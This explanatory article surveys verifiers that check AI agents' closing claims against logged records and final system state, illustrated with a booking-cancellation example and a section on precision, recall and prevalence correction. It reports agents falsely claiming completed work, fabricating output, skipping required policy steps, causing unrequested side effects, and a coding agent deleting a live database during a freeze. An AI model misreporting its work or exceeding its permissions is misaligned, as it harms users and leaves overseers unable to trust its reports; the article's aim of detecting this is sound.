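# Verifiers that check AI agents' claims against evidence and the state they leave behind

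## What a verifier of AI agents does

An AI agent is a model, usually a language model, that carries out a task by using tools, such as clicking through web pages, running commands, editing files or sending calls to a database. When it stops, it normally writes a short message about what it did. A verifier is a separate component that checks, after the agent has acted, whether the agent completed the task and whether the statements in that message are true. Some verifiers are a few lines of code that query a database. Others are language models that read everything the agent did, and some of the most recent ones operate the software themselves to look for evidence.

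An agent produces its closing message the same way it produces any other text, so the message can describe a success that never happened. A verifier therefore checks the agent's claims against evidence and the state the agent left behind.

### One booking, from request to verdict

We will use one invented example throughout. A customer asks a travel company's support agent to cancel booking B-417 and refund it. Company policy requires the agent to check the customer's identity and get their consent before cancelling anything. The agent makes several calls to the booking and payment systems and then reports, "I confirmed with you, cancelled B-417 and refunded $120 to your card."

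The **record** is the logged sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results, including screenshots for agents that work on a screen. Many papers call it the trajectory or trace. The **final state** is what the environment contains after the agent has stopped. Here that means the row for B-417 in the bookings table, the entries in the payment ledger, and everything else the agent could have reached. The **state difference** is what changed between the state before the agent started and the final state. In a clean run, it would consist of one changed booking status, one refund entry, and whatever the systems log routinely.

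A **claim** is a statement by the agent about what it did or what is now the case. The agent's single sentence contains at least five:

- the agent asked the customer to confirm, and the customer did so, before the agent acted;
- booking B-417 now has the status "cancelled";
- a refund went out;
- the refund was for $120;
- the money went to the customer's card, and not to a voucher balance or somebody else's card.

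The customer also relies on nothing else having changed, though the agent never said so. Checking the five stated claims would not reveal that the agent had also cancelled booking B-418. To catch that, a verifier has to compare the whole state before and after the agent acted, including the rows that the agent's sentence does not mention.

"Confirmed with you" is also vague. It could refer to consent, identity or both, and on the most natural reading the agent's message omits the identity check that policy requires. A verifier therefore needs the task's requirements as well as the agent's claims. These include outcome requirements, which cover what must be true at the end (the booking status, the refund), and process requirements, which cover how the agent must get there (identity first, then consent, then the cancellation).

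A verifier outputs a **verdict**, which in the simplest designs is either success or failure. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on verifying agents that operate computers, adds abstention for cases where the available evidence does not settle the question. In the paper, the agent's own statement that it has finished "remains a claim to verify". The verifier can use the statement to decide where to look, but the statement alone cannot establish that the agent met a requirement.

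The verdict on an agent's task can differ from the verdict on its claims. Suppose the payment system is down and the agent writes "I cancelled B-417 but could not issue the refund." The task has failed, but every claim is true. Or suppose the agent cancels and refunds correctly without asking the customer anything, then writes "I confirmed with you." The final state is what the customer wanted, but the claim is false and the agent has broken the company's policy. If a verifier returns only pass or fail, its designers have to decide how to combine the two verdicts.

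### How often agents misreport their work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement. The researchers gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as vetting a collection of mathematical proofs or deciding whether a payments service was ready to ship, and ran nearly every model twenty times on each job. All the files in a job fitted within each model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), and nobody broke the tools or told the agents to lie. The researchers used the tool logs to compute which files' contents had ever reached the agent. The test was lenient, since an agent counted as having touched a file if it had received one line unique to that file.

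In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent's closing report explicitly claimed that it had reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% the report didn't mention the gap, so 80.4% of the reports were misleading. That share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Unlike the count of untouched files, the split between these categories depends partly on the judgment of the language model that sorted the reports.

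Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, against 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted the gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users at least knew that the review was partial. In a separate experiment on six of the models, requiring the agent to hand parts of the job to subagents raised coverage, but the agent still failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of incomplete reviews, depending on the model.

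These numbers do not carry over to agents in general. The researchers used only five scenarios, developed largely by trial and error on Claude Opus, and made them demanding because simpler file sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. An agent that has to cancel one booking has much less reason to skip work than one that has to read a large directory.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studies tasks closer to the booking and defines false success as a mismatch between an agent's claim of completion and the state of the environment. On AppWorld, a suite of personal-app tasks scored by checking the contents of a database, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. So when such an agent fails, it will usually tell the user that it succeeded. Because the figure is a share of failures rather than attempts, an agent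 that seldom fails would seldom make this false claim.

The evidence is mixed on which tasks deserve the most suspicion. Advani found that agents falsely claimed success more often on easier tasks, where they did little exploration before claiming completion. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that cheating is concentrated on METR's hardest tasks. Cheating and false completion are different measures, so both results may hold, but neither supports checking only the hard tasks or only the easy ones.

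Many false reports are mostly true but overstate what the agent achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) catalogues false claims in coding work and classes 69.3% of them as overstatements. In one case, an agent's local work succeeded, but the changes still had to be pushed to the contributor's fork (that person's own copy of the code). In another, a database migration had to create the same indexes for new, rebuilt and recovered tables. The agent declared all tasks complete after two tests passed, but under certain conditions the code returned early without ensuring that the indexes existed. A booking agent would make a similar error if it submitted a refund request, received an acknowledgement and wrote "refunded".

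Developers now measure the behaviour and publish the results in system cards, which document the testing of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a score for "false completion claims", meaning claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. Anthropic found that Opus 5 misled users about as often as its earlier models or less often, but its review of training episodes still found cases where the model fabricated output for work it had not done. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of misleading final messages in coding, including false reports of completed actions and of verification. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times that of the newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose the tasks to elicit dishonesty, so the comparison between models is more informative than the absolute rates. The developers' own tests seem to show real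 progress, but Smyth and colleagues did not test Astra, and the older Sol was misleading in 56 of its 59 incomplete reviews.

The best-known case outside the laboratory is from July 2025, when, according to Fortune (2025), a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin also alleged that the agent had fabricated reports and user data. Most details come from Lemkin's own posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

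Lemkin could not tell whether the agent had made up its answer about the rollback or did not know of the recovery options. The distinction hardly matters for a verifier, because "a rollback will not work" is a claim about the system that someone can test by attempting a rollback on a copy.

### Guards, confidence scores and fact-checkers

Several other components sit near an agent and do work that resembles verification.

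A guard approves or blocks an action before it runs. OpenAI says its coding agent, Codex, has a guard called Auto-review, in which a second model assesses certain commands that would run outside a restricted area and blocks those it considers unsafe. In the booking example, a guard could hold back the cancellation until the record contains an identity check. It could not confirm that the payment system accepted the refund or judge the agent's closing message, because neither the refund nor the message would exist yet. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that a sequence of individually approved operations can still add up to an outcome nobody authorised. A verifier runs after the action, when it may be too late to do anything about a deletion except report it. Guards and verifiers can work together. Huang cites a proposal from Google DeepMind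 that people should delegate a task to an agent only if they can verify its outcome automatically, which makes having a verifier a condition for starting the task.

A confidence score is a number for how likely an answer is to be right. It often comes from the model that gave the answer, and models' reports about their own work can be unreliable. Anthropic describes an episode in which Opus 5 had to score how likely a body of code was to compile. The model settled on 0.85 several times in its private reasoning, then output 0.82 without explanation. In another episode, it guessed the answer to a visual puzzle and presented the guess as the result of an analysis it never did. Even perfectly calibrated scores would not replace a verifier. If the booking agent correctly gives each refund a 95% chance of success, one refund in twenty still fails, and it takes a query to the payment ledger, not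 the scores, to identify which customers are missing their money.

Fact-checking compares a text with documents or general knowledge, which works for a sentence like "airlines must refund cancelled flights". Whether an agent refunded $120 to a particular card depends on what the agent just did, so no reference work contains the answer. Smyth and colleagues make the same distinction between hallucination, which researchers judge against the input or world knowledge, and overclaiming, which they check against the agent's tool records. The agent already has those records in its context when it writes a false report, so a lack of information does not explain the error.

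### What people use the verdicts for

Verifiers have four main uses, and a wrong verdict does different damage in each.

Verifiers score benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing agents. The verifier decides which attempts count as successes, so its mistakes directly affect the published success rates.

A verifier's verdict can set the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. If the verifier accepts a failed attempt, training strengthens the behavior that led to the failure. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI has attributed false claims that its o3 model made about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful.

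**Choosing among attempts.** Developers run an agent several times and keep an attempt that the verifier accepts, either to give to the user or to use as an example for training later models. This works well for code, where discarded attempts use only computing time. For B-417, the attempts would need to run on a copy of the booking system, because each attempt on the real system could refund the customer again.

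A verifier can decide whether the user is told that a task is done. It checks the agent's message before the user sees it, and can let the message through, send the agent back to finish, or pass the case to a person. With a live booking, for example, the verifier has no answer key and must decide while the user waits.

### From written checks to investigation

Benchmarks for computer-using agents, such as WebArena for websites, OSWorld for desktops and AndroidWorld for phones, typically rely on a short program, written for each task, that inspects the application afterwards and compares its state with the expected result. This requires a programmer for every task and a state that a program can read, which rules out most of what people ask agents to do. In 2024 Pan and colleagues had models that can read images judge attempts from their screenshots, which made it possible to check tasks for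 which nobody had written a program. But such a judge depends on the screenshots it receives, and the decisive one may be missing. An edit can look complete on screen while the file remains unsaved. In 2026 several groups responded with verifiers that gather their own evidence. The verifier from Sun and colleagues inspects the application, lists the requirements in the instruction, and then chooses whether to examine a screen, open a file or query a database for each requirement still in doubt.

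## What the agent's report, the record and the final state can each show

The **report** is the set of claims in the agent's closing message, which for B-417 is the single sentence about confirming, cancelling and refunding. The record contains this message along with tool calls, replies and screenshots. A tool call shows what the agent asked a system to do, a reply shows what the system returned, and a screenshot shows what an interface displayed at one moment. The final state is outside the record, and a verifier reads it by opening a file or querying a table after the agent has stopped.

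The agent's report shows only what the agent said. Sometimes that is what needs checking. If policy requires the agent to tell the customer the amount of the refund, the message shows whether the agent did so, but it can't show that the refund was made.

The record shows the order of events, which the final state usually does not. However, the tool replies in the record can be incomplete. According to an instruction in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), a tool may return only "success", omit stored fields or hide side effects. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports an audit of every state-changing request in 5,825 agent runs. Such an audit covers what the agent sent and what the platform returned, but not the environment's final state.

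Records can also be damaged, so a gap in the record is weak evidence that something did not happen. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that showed a directory listing where the reply to a version check should have been. The verifier rejected a correct attempt because it could not find the version number. A stronger model in the same role confirmed the version from other entries in the log.

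The final state shows what is now the case, whatever the agent said. It rarely shows who made the changes or in what order, and a verifier can only tell what changed if it also has a copy from before the agent started. The verifier may also be unable to read the whole state. Sun, Chen and colleagues capture a fixed set of directories, so a file's absence from the capture doesn't prove that the file doesn't exist if it could be somewhere else.

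Requirements within one task can need different evidence, and some need two sources at once. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on a house fund. The stored savings goal should be $20,000, which the verifier can read from the final state. The Amazon total in the saved report should match the account data, but the report contains $1,147 and the record shows that the account lookup returned $1,832.48. The verifier has to compare the two figures to find the error. The agent should also have consulted the Chase account before it reported the total, and only the record shows whether it did.

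### Outcome and process requirements

The Chase lookup is a process requirement, and the savings goal is an outcome requirement. Sanayei and colleagues tested verifiers on 2,586 human-labelled criteria, of which 411 concerned process. They scored each verifier on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalised both missed failures and false alarms. Two verifiers that could inspect only the state scored 0.88 and 0.90 on the process criteria, against 0.97 for the researchers' own verifier, which reads both sources. The gap was smaller on outcome criteria, at 0.93 against 0.96. Access to both sources explains only part of the difference, since another verifier that had it scored 0.82 on process criteria.

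The line between the two kinds of requirement depends partly on what the system records. An identity check is a step the agent takes during the task, but if the bank's software logs it, the check also leaves a row in a database. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating verifiers automatically, describes a case that depends on such a row.

A simulated bank customer asks whether her spending qualifies her for a rebate on her card's annual fee. The agent should verify her identity, check her transactions and tell her that she qualifies, and by the end the database should contain her application for another card. The researchers took a successful run and removed the agent's call to log the identity verification, along with the reply to it. The dialogue still included the agent's request for identity details and the customer's date of birth and address, but the database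 no longer had any record of a verification, and the benchmark's official verifier failed the altered run.

A coding agent working without Veritas's extra instructions wrote a verifier that accepted either a new verification row in the database or a suitable conversation. This verifier passed the run because it found words such as "date of birth" in the tested agent's messages and the customer's details in her own. The verifier Veritas generated accepted only the database row, so it failed the run, which matched the official verdict.

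The dialogue shows that the customer supplied her details, but not that the agent compared them with the bank's file or logged the result. The database row is not enough on its own either, because the agent creates it by calling a tool. An agent that called the tool without asking the customer anything would leave a similar row and pass a check that looked only for the row. The verifier would also have to check the dialogue to catch this.

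### Three versions of the same ranking

Zhang and colleagues give their verifier generator an explicit order of precedence. The verifier compares the states before and after the run wherever that can settle a requirement, and consults the record only for what the states cannot show. They chose this order because the record is the easiest evidence for an agent to fake. For instance, the agent can write that it cancelled a booking when it did not. This is a good reason to distrust the agent's messages, but it applies less well to other parts of the record, such as replies from a payment system, which the agent normally cannot write.

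VeriCUA, the verifier for computer-using agents, divides evidence differently. Sun and colleagues call evidence **attested** if it is an observation of the task's state, and **asserted** if it reflects what the agent intended or claimed. File reads, database queries and screenshots taken after an action are attested. The agent's action log and closing message are asserted, and so is a screenshot taken before an action if the question is what that action achieved. The verifier can use asserted evidence only to guide its search. Screenshots in the record that show an action's effect still count as good evidence.

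Agent-as-a-Verifier sets a minimum standard of evidence for each requirement before any check runs. The minimum is either "record", the logged tool calls and their results, or "world", the state that the agent delivered. Record evidence can neither satisfy nor refute a requirement marked "world". Sun, Chen and colleagues also give the whole task a verdict of "unverified" if every requirement holds but all the evidence comes from the record.

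Suppose the payment system replied "refund accepted, $120" and the verifier cannot access the ledger. Under Veritas's rule, the verifier can use the reply because the state is unavailable. Under Agent-as-a-Verifier, the reply would not be enough to settle a requirement marked "world". If the agent worked through a browser, VeriCUA could use a screenshot of the payment page taken after the click.

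The designs also differ on requirements about the agent's route and on requirements that nothing can settle:

| Design | A process requirement, such as consent | A requirement that no evidence settles |
|---|---|---|
| Veritas (Zhang and colleagues) | The record is the main evidence | The verifier leaves it unchecked, so the attempt can still pass |
| VeriCUA (Sun and colleagues) | The verifier's instructions tell it to judge the end state and ignore the route | The verifier abstains if it has access to the live system; with only a recording, it falls back on a first judgment made before the detailed search |
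| Agent-as-a-Verifier (Sun, Chen and colleagues) | The record can satisfy it, but cannot support the whole outcome alone | If every other check holds, the verdict is "partial", which ranks below "verified" |

The last column matters most when the verdict triggers an action. Leaving a requirement unchecked avoids rejecting good work because of an invented test, but a customer who sees "passed" will not know that the verifier never checked the refund. A "partial" verdict at least shows that something was left unchecked.

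The ranking's own effect on verdicts is hard to isolate. When Zhang and colleagues removed the instructions that contain it, the verifier's agreement with official verdicts on a customer-service benchmark fell from 0.79 to 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranking may account for only part of this small drop, because the same instructions also list the inputs the verifier will receive, and the researchers ran each configuration only once.

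The final state is also much weaker evidence when the verifier compares it with something the agent produced. In one task, Agent-as-a-Verifier checked the contents of a recovered database against the agent's own repaired copy, and accepted the attempt on that circular evidence. Replacing the verifier's model with a stronger one did not fix the error. The final state is better evidence of what the database contains than the agent's word, but checking whether those contents are correct requires a source that the agent did not produce.

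### Cases that the record settles

For B-417, only the record can show that the customer consented before the refund, because the bookings table has no column for consent or its timing. The verifier has to find the customer's agreement in the record, decide whether the words amount to consent, and confirm that they came before the calls that cancelled the booking and sent the money. A company could have the customer press a button to consent and store the time of the press. Consent would then be part of the state, and the agent could not create the entry itself.

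The final state also can't show whether the agent reached the right result by forbidden means. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this **corrupt success**, with examples such as skipped policy checks and fabricated communications. The paper evaluates what the agent achieved, how efficiently it worked, how well it served the user, whether it complied with policy and whether its statements rest on data it observed. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, that evaluation found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark. The outcome is right in corrupt success and wrong in false success, so a verifier that reads only the database can catch false success but will miss corrupt success.

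The rate of corrupt success depends heavily on which rules count. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines 58 runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model several generations old, and finds at least one procedural violation in 48 of them. However, the violations it counts include writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which happened 449 times across the agent's full set of runs. A bank would care much more about a missing identity check, so an overall violation rate is of little use without a breakdown by rule.

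### Cases that the state settles

A screenshot taken after an agent types an edit shows that the words appeared, which is good evidence for a requirement about the display, but it cannot show that the agent saved the file. VeriCUA therefore separates volatile observations, such as the current screen, from persistent ones, such as stored files. When it has live access, it confirms a requirement only with at least one persistent observation. In a test on Android tasks, Sun and colleagues added reads of stored state to a verifier that had used only the interface, and every additional correct verdict relied on a file or an app's stored data. If the only remaining evidence is a recording that ends before any save, it may be impossible to tell whether the agent saved the file.

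A verifier needs the state difference to detect unrequested side effects, such as the accidental cancellation of B-418. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on 201 office tasks and finds unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs. They occurred in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the requested goal, and a check limited to that goal would have passed those runs. Side effects were most common when instructions were ambiguous, but they still occurred in 8.4% of runs on tasks where the trap was something else.

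*Agent-Diff* (2026) describes a strict form of the comparison, in which the checker lists every row that was added, deleted or updated and fails the task if it finds any change the task did not call for. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a prepared correct version, which also catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. Additional checks cover what the database cannot show. Exact counts matter too. In one of VeriCUA's cases, an agent asked to record one video recorded three, and two other verifiers accepted the run.

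If other staff were using the booking system at the same time, the state difference might not show who cancelled B-418, and the verifier would need the agent's tool calls to tell whether the agent did it. The record is also better for detecting temporary effects. If the agent cancelled B-418 and then reinstated it, the states before and after might be identical, even if the customer had already received a cancellation notice.

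### Cases that no source settles in time

Suppose the refund takes two days to clear. When the agent stops, the record contains the payment system's acknowledgement and the ledger entry is marked "pending". If the verifier requires a completed payment, it will reject agents that did everything right, but if it treats "pending" as completed, it will also accept refunds that the bank later returns. The verifier has to check the ledger again later to find out whether the money arrived.

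If the verifier waits, the customer may rebook or another employee may change the entry. Researchers often avoid this by freezing the environment. VeriCUA checks Android tasks against a snapshot of the phone saved at the end of the run, and Sun, Chen and colleagues cut off network access so that a check on a past run does not query a remote system that has since changed. Frozen copies make verdicts repeatable, but a refund that was pending when the copy was made will always appear as pending in it. For a live refund, the verifier would do better to abstain and schedule a second check.

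A verifier may never be able to fully check whether an email reached another organisation. The sender's mail system can show that a message went out, to which address and with which attachment, but not whether the recipient's system put it in an inbox or discarded it. The verifier has no other source that could confirm delivery, so the designs in the table would leave it unchecked, abstain or return "partial". The verifier built by Sanayei and colleagues is stricter. It rejects any claim whose source it cannot retrieve and counts criteria still unresolved at the end as unmet, so an agent could fail even though its email arrived. A better requirement would be that the sent folder contains one message to the right address with the right file attached, and the agent should claim only that it sent the message.

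### SAGE, a verifier built on the state difference

*SAGE* (Khoury, Lin and Mishra, 2026) checks each turn of booking and support dialogues by comparing what the user and agent said with the fields the agent is filling in, such as the destination and number of people. This "state" is narrower than the travel company's database, so correctly filled fields do not prove that a booking exists.

In the paper's example, a user asks to book in Oxford, and the agent fluently confirms Cambridge without recording how many people are coming. SAGE uses the workflow's rules and the changes to the fields to generate separate questions about four faults:

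- an ignored user value, where the user supplied a value and the agent did not store it;
- a wrong next field, where the agent asks for something out of the permitted order;
- a premature confirmation, where the agent confirms before the conditions for doing so hold;
- an unsupported value, where the agent stores something that the conversation does not support.

Simple rules answer most questions about the first three faults. For unsupported values, a small language model estimates the probability that the conversation supports the value and the probability that it contradicts it, and abstains if the two are less than 0.20 apart. A turn fails if SAGE finds any fault, passes if SAGE answers every question and finds none, and is otherwise undecided. In the main results, however, Khoury and colleagues count undecided turns as acceptable, which removes much of the protection that abstention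 offers.

On 250 turns, 126 of them with a planted fault, the version of SAGE that uses no large language model flagged 85% of the faulty turns. Its published precision implies that it also flagged about 11% of the good ones. A GPT-4.1 judge that saw the same fields flagged 94% of the faulty turns and about 42% of the good ones. SAGE balanced the two kinds of error better and needed no paid model calls, but it missed more faults. Showing the fields to GPT-4.1 did not reliably help, and in one setup it lowered the judge's combined score from 0.92 to 0.83. The design of the questions may matter as much as access to the state.

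Two people then reviewed a sample of turns without knowing where the faults were. They agreed that all 14 premature confirmations and 95% of the unsupported values were failures, but agreed on only 1 of 30 ignored user values. They could see the fields, so either they did not compare every field with the user's words or they did not consider the omission a failure. The study does not show which.

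The planted faults also make SAGE look better than it might in use. The researchers created premature confirmations by leaving a required field empty, which is the condition SAGE's rule tests for. On a set of customer-service dialogues, SAGE missed 5 of 103 faults because the agent stated a value that it never stored. SAGE looks for unsupported values among the fields that changed, so it can miss a false statement that changes no field.

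## Precision, recall and the costs of wrong verdicts

Whether SAGE or the GPT-4.1 judge is the better verifier depends on how common faults are and how harmful a missed fault is compared with a false alarm. Researchers usually summarise this trade-off in one or two scores, but several of the scores they use change when the tasks change, even if the verifier stays the same.

Researchers score a verifier by comparing its verdicts with **reference labels**, the verdicts they treat as correct. These labels can also be wrong, but the calculations below assume they are right.

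### Four kinds of verdict

Suppose the travel company's agent attempts 1,000 cancellations like B-417 and only 100 truly succeed. The share that truly succeed, here 10%, is the **base rate**. The verifier accepts 69 of the 100 successes and 72 of the 900 failures:

| | Truly succeeded | Truly failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 69 true positives (TP) | 72 false positives (FP) | 141 |
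| Verifier rejects | 31 false negatives (FN) | 828 true negatives (TN) | 859 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a **false acceptance**, and a false negative is a **false rejection**. The bookings are invented, but the error rates come from a real verifier. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which judges web agents from their screenshots and action logs. On 106 human-labeled attempts, it accepted 69% of the true successes and 8% of the failures.

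The common measures combine the four cells in different ways:

| Measure | What it gives | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of accepted attempts that truly succeeded | TP / (TP + FP) | 69 / 141 = 0.49 |
| Recall | Share of true successes that the verifier accepted | TP / (TP + FN) | 69 / 100 = 0.69 |
| False acceptance rate | Share of failures that the verifier accepted | FP / (FP + TN) | 72 / 900 = 0.08 |
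| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 138 / 241 = 0.57 |
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that match the label | (TP + TN) / all | 897 / 1,000 = 0.897 |

Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the accuracy, 0.897. The chance agreement $p_e$ is the accuracy the verifier would have if it assigned the same number of acceptances at random. It would agree with the label on a success with probability 0.141 × 0.10 and on a failure with probability 0.859 × 0.90, for a total of 0.787. Kappa is therefore 0.110 / 0.213, or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

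Accuracy misleads most when successes are rare. A verifier that rejected all 1,000 attempts would have an accuracy of 0.90, slightly higher than the real verifier's, and a kappa of 0. In VeriCUA's test on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software, the agent succeeded in 23.7% of its attempts, so rejecting everything would have been 76.3% accurate. Sun and colleagues report an accuracy of 71.6% for a model that judged from the final screenshot and 76.9% for automatically written checking scripts. VeriCUA itself reached 86.4%.

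### Papers disagree about what counts as positive

Precision and recall depend on which class is counted as positive. Sun and colleagues chose success, so VeriCUA's precision of 80.3% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld means that about 80 of every 100 attempts it accepted had succeeded. Sanayei and colleagues chose unmet criteria for their verifier, Sauron, because these are rarer than met ones and finding them is central to verification. Sauron's precision of 0.94 means that 94 of every 100 criteria it flagged as unmet were unmet. The two figures can't be used to rank the verifiers, because one measures how often accepted attempts had succeeded and the other how often flagged criteria were unmet.

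Converting Sauron's scores requires only its recall (0.97) and the share of criteria that were unmet (roughly 30%). About 99% of the criteria that Sauron accepted as met were actually met, and it accepted about 97% of all the criteria that were met.

If failure were the positive class in the booking example, precision would be 828 / 859, recall would be 828 / 900, and F1 would rise from 0.57 to 0.94 with the same verdicts. Accuracy and kappa would stay the same, because they treat the two classes symmetrically.

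### Why precision changes with the tasks

Now suppose that the agent improves and 500 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. If the verifier's error rates stay the same, it accepts 345 successes and 40 failures, and its precision rises from 0.49 to 0.90. In general, with base rate $p$, recall $r$ and false acceptance rate $f$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

Epidemiologists call precision the positive predictive value, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the same formula for a diagnostic test. When successes are rare, precision can be low even with a small false acceptance rate, because that rate applies to a large number of failures. As successes become more common in this example, precision rises but accuracy falls from 0.897 to 0.805, because the verifier is worse at recognising successes than failures. Kappa rises from 0.52 to 0.61.

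In the VeriCUA experiments, the screenshot judge had a precision of 68.2% on OSWorld, where the agent succeeded 44.3% of the time, and 42.9% on ScienceBoard, where it succeeded less often. Most of the drop came from the lower success rate, which would have cut precision to about 46% even if the judge's error rates had stayed the same as on OSWorld. The judge's recall was also lower on ScienceBoard, but its false acceptance rate was slightly better, at 24.8% against 27.9%. Precision therefore depends on the tasks as well as the verifier, and a company whose agent has a different success rate cannot expect the same precision.

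Recall and the false acceptance rate do not depend on the base rate, so neither does their difference, $r - f$, which statisticians call **Youden's J**. It is 0.61 in both versions of the booking example. **Balanced accuracy**, the average of recall and the share of failures rejected, is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1. These measures still depend on how hard the attempts are to judge. VeriCUA's balanced accuracy on recorded attempts was 86.3% on the full human-labeled OSReward set and 68.3% on its hard subset.

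### Correcting a measured success rate

In the first version of the example, a benchmark that reported the share of accepted attempts would put the agent's success rate at 14.1%, when the truth is 10%. If the error rates are known, the true rate follows from simple algebra. Let $q$ be the share of attempts the verifier accepts. Some of those are true successes and the rest are false acceptances:

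$$q = rp + f(1-p) = f + (r-f)p$$

Solving for $p$ gives:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

With $q = 0.141$, $r = 0.69$ and $f = 0.08$, the result is 0.061 / 0.61 = 0.10, the true rate.

This correction comes from medicine. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the formula for adjusting it. Most of this literature uses the medical terms, sensitivity for recall and specificity for $1 - f$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to language models that grade other models, where the usual practice is to report the raw share of accepted answers.

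Lee and colleagues also show that the raw share overstates the true success rate when that rate is below $f / (f + 1 - r)$ and understates it above that point. For the booking verifier, the crossover is 0.08 / 0.39, or about 21%. If an agent's true success rate rose from 10% to 50%, the raw share would rise from 14.1% to 38.5%, so a gain of 40 points would look like one of 24.

The effect of the correction also depends on the raw rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a model to judge whether two reviews of a scientific paper raise the same criticism. The judge had a recall of 87.1% and a false acceptance rate of 3.2%. At those rates, a raw share of 20% stays at 20% after correction, but a raw share of 6% falls to about 3.3%. The raw 6% is nearly double the corrected share because just over half of the positives are mistakes.

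### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by $r - f$, which magnifies any error in the numerator. If a verifier accepts failures as often as successes, $r - f$ is zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the verifier then accepts the same share of cases whatever the true success rate is, so the true rate can't be estimated from that share.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The system's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers then found 23 distinct defects in them. A gate that accepts everything has a recall of 1 and a false acceptance rate of 1, so the formula that corrects the pass rate for the gate's errors becomes zero divided by zero. The gate could fail a conversation only for a crash, a missing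 reply or a broken hard-coded check, so nobody could have calculated the number of bad orders from its output.

Even when a verifier is good, estimates of its error rates are unreliable if they come from only a few labelled examples. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often models recommend items that exist in a shop's catalogue. For one catalogue, the automatic matcher's specificity was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four rates corrected for the matcher's errors were negative.

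The booking example has this weakness too. The results of Rosset and colleagues imply that only about 17 of the 106 attempts truly succeeded, so a 95% interval around the recall of 0.69 runs from below 0.5 to above 0.85. Lee and colleagues give an interval for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty about the verifier's errors:

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{r(1-r)}{m_1}}{(r-f)^2}$$

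The three terms come from the $n$ new attempts, the $m_0$ labelled failures and the $m_1$ labelled successes. With 1,000 new attempts, 89 labelled failures and 17 labelled successes, the corrected estimate of 10% has an interval from 0 to about 20%. Almost three quarters of the variance comes from the false acceptance rate, since nine attempts in ten are failures and the verifier could wrongly accept any of them. The company would therefore learn more by labelling extra failures than by labelling extra successes or running the agent again. Lee and colleagues automate that choice by labelling a small pilot sample, then dividing the remaining labels between failures and successes to shorten the interval.

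A correction can also leave no clear difference between two experimental conditions. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), it reduced the measured difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, which includes zero.

The most serious failure occurs when the error rates come from a different agent. Lee and colleagues show that the correction survives a change in the success rate, provided the verifier's errors depend only on whether an attempt is correct. That assumption would let developers measure $r$ and $f$ once and reuse them for every new agent. Rosset and colleagues report figures that show what happens when it fails. They scored two agents on the web benchmark Online-Mind2Web with the benchmark's own verifier and used the Universal Verifier's outcome verdicts as the reference:

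| | Fara-7B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted by the benchmark's verifier | 32.2% | 62.0% |
| Its recall | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Its false acceptance rate | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Reference success rate | 15.8% | 48.6% |
| Corrected with the agent's own error rates | 15% | 48% |
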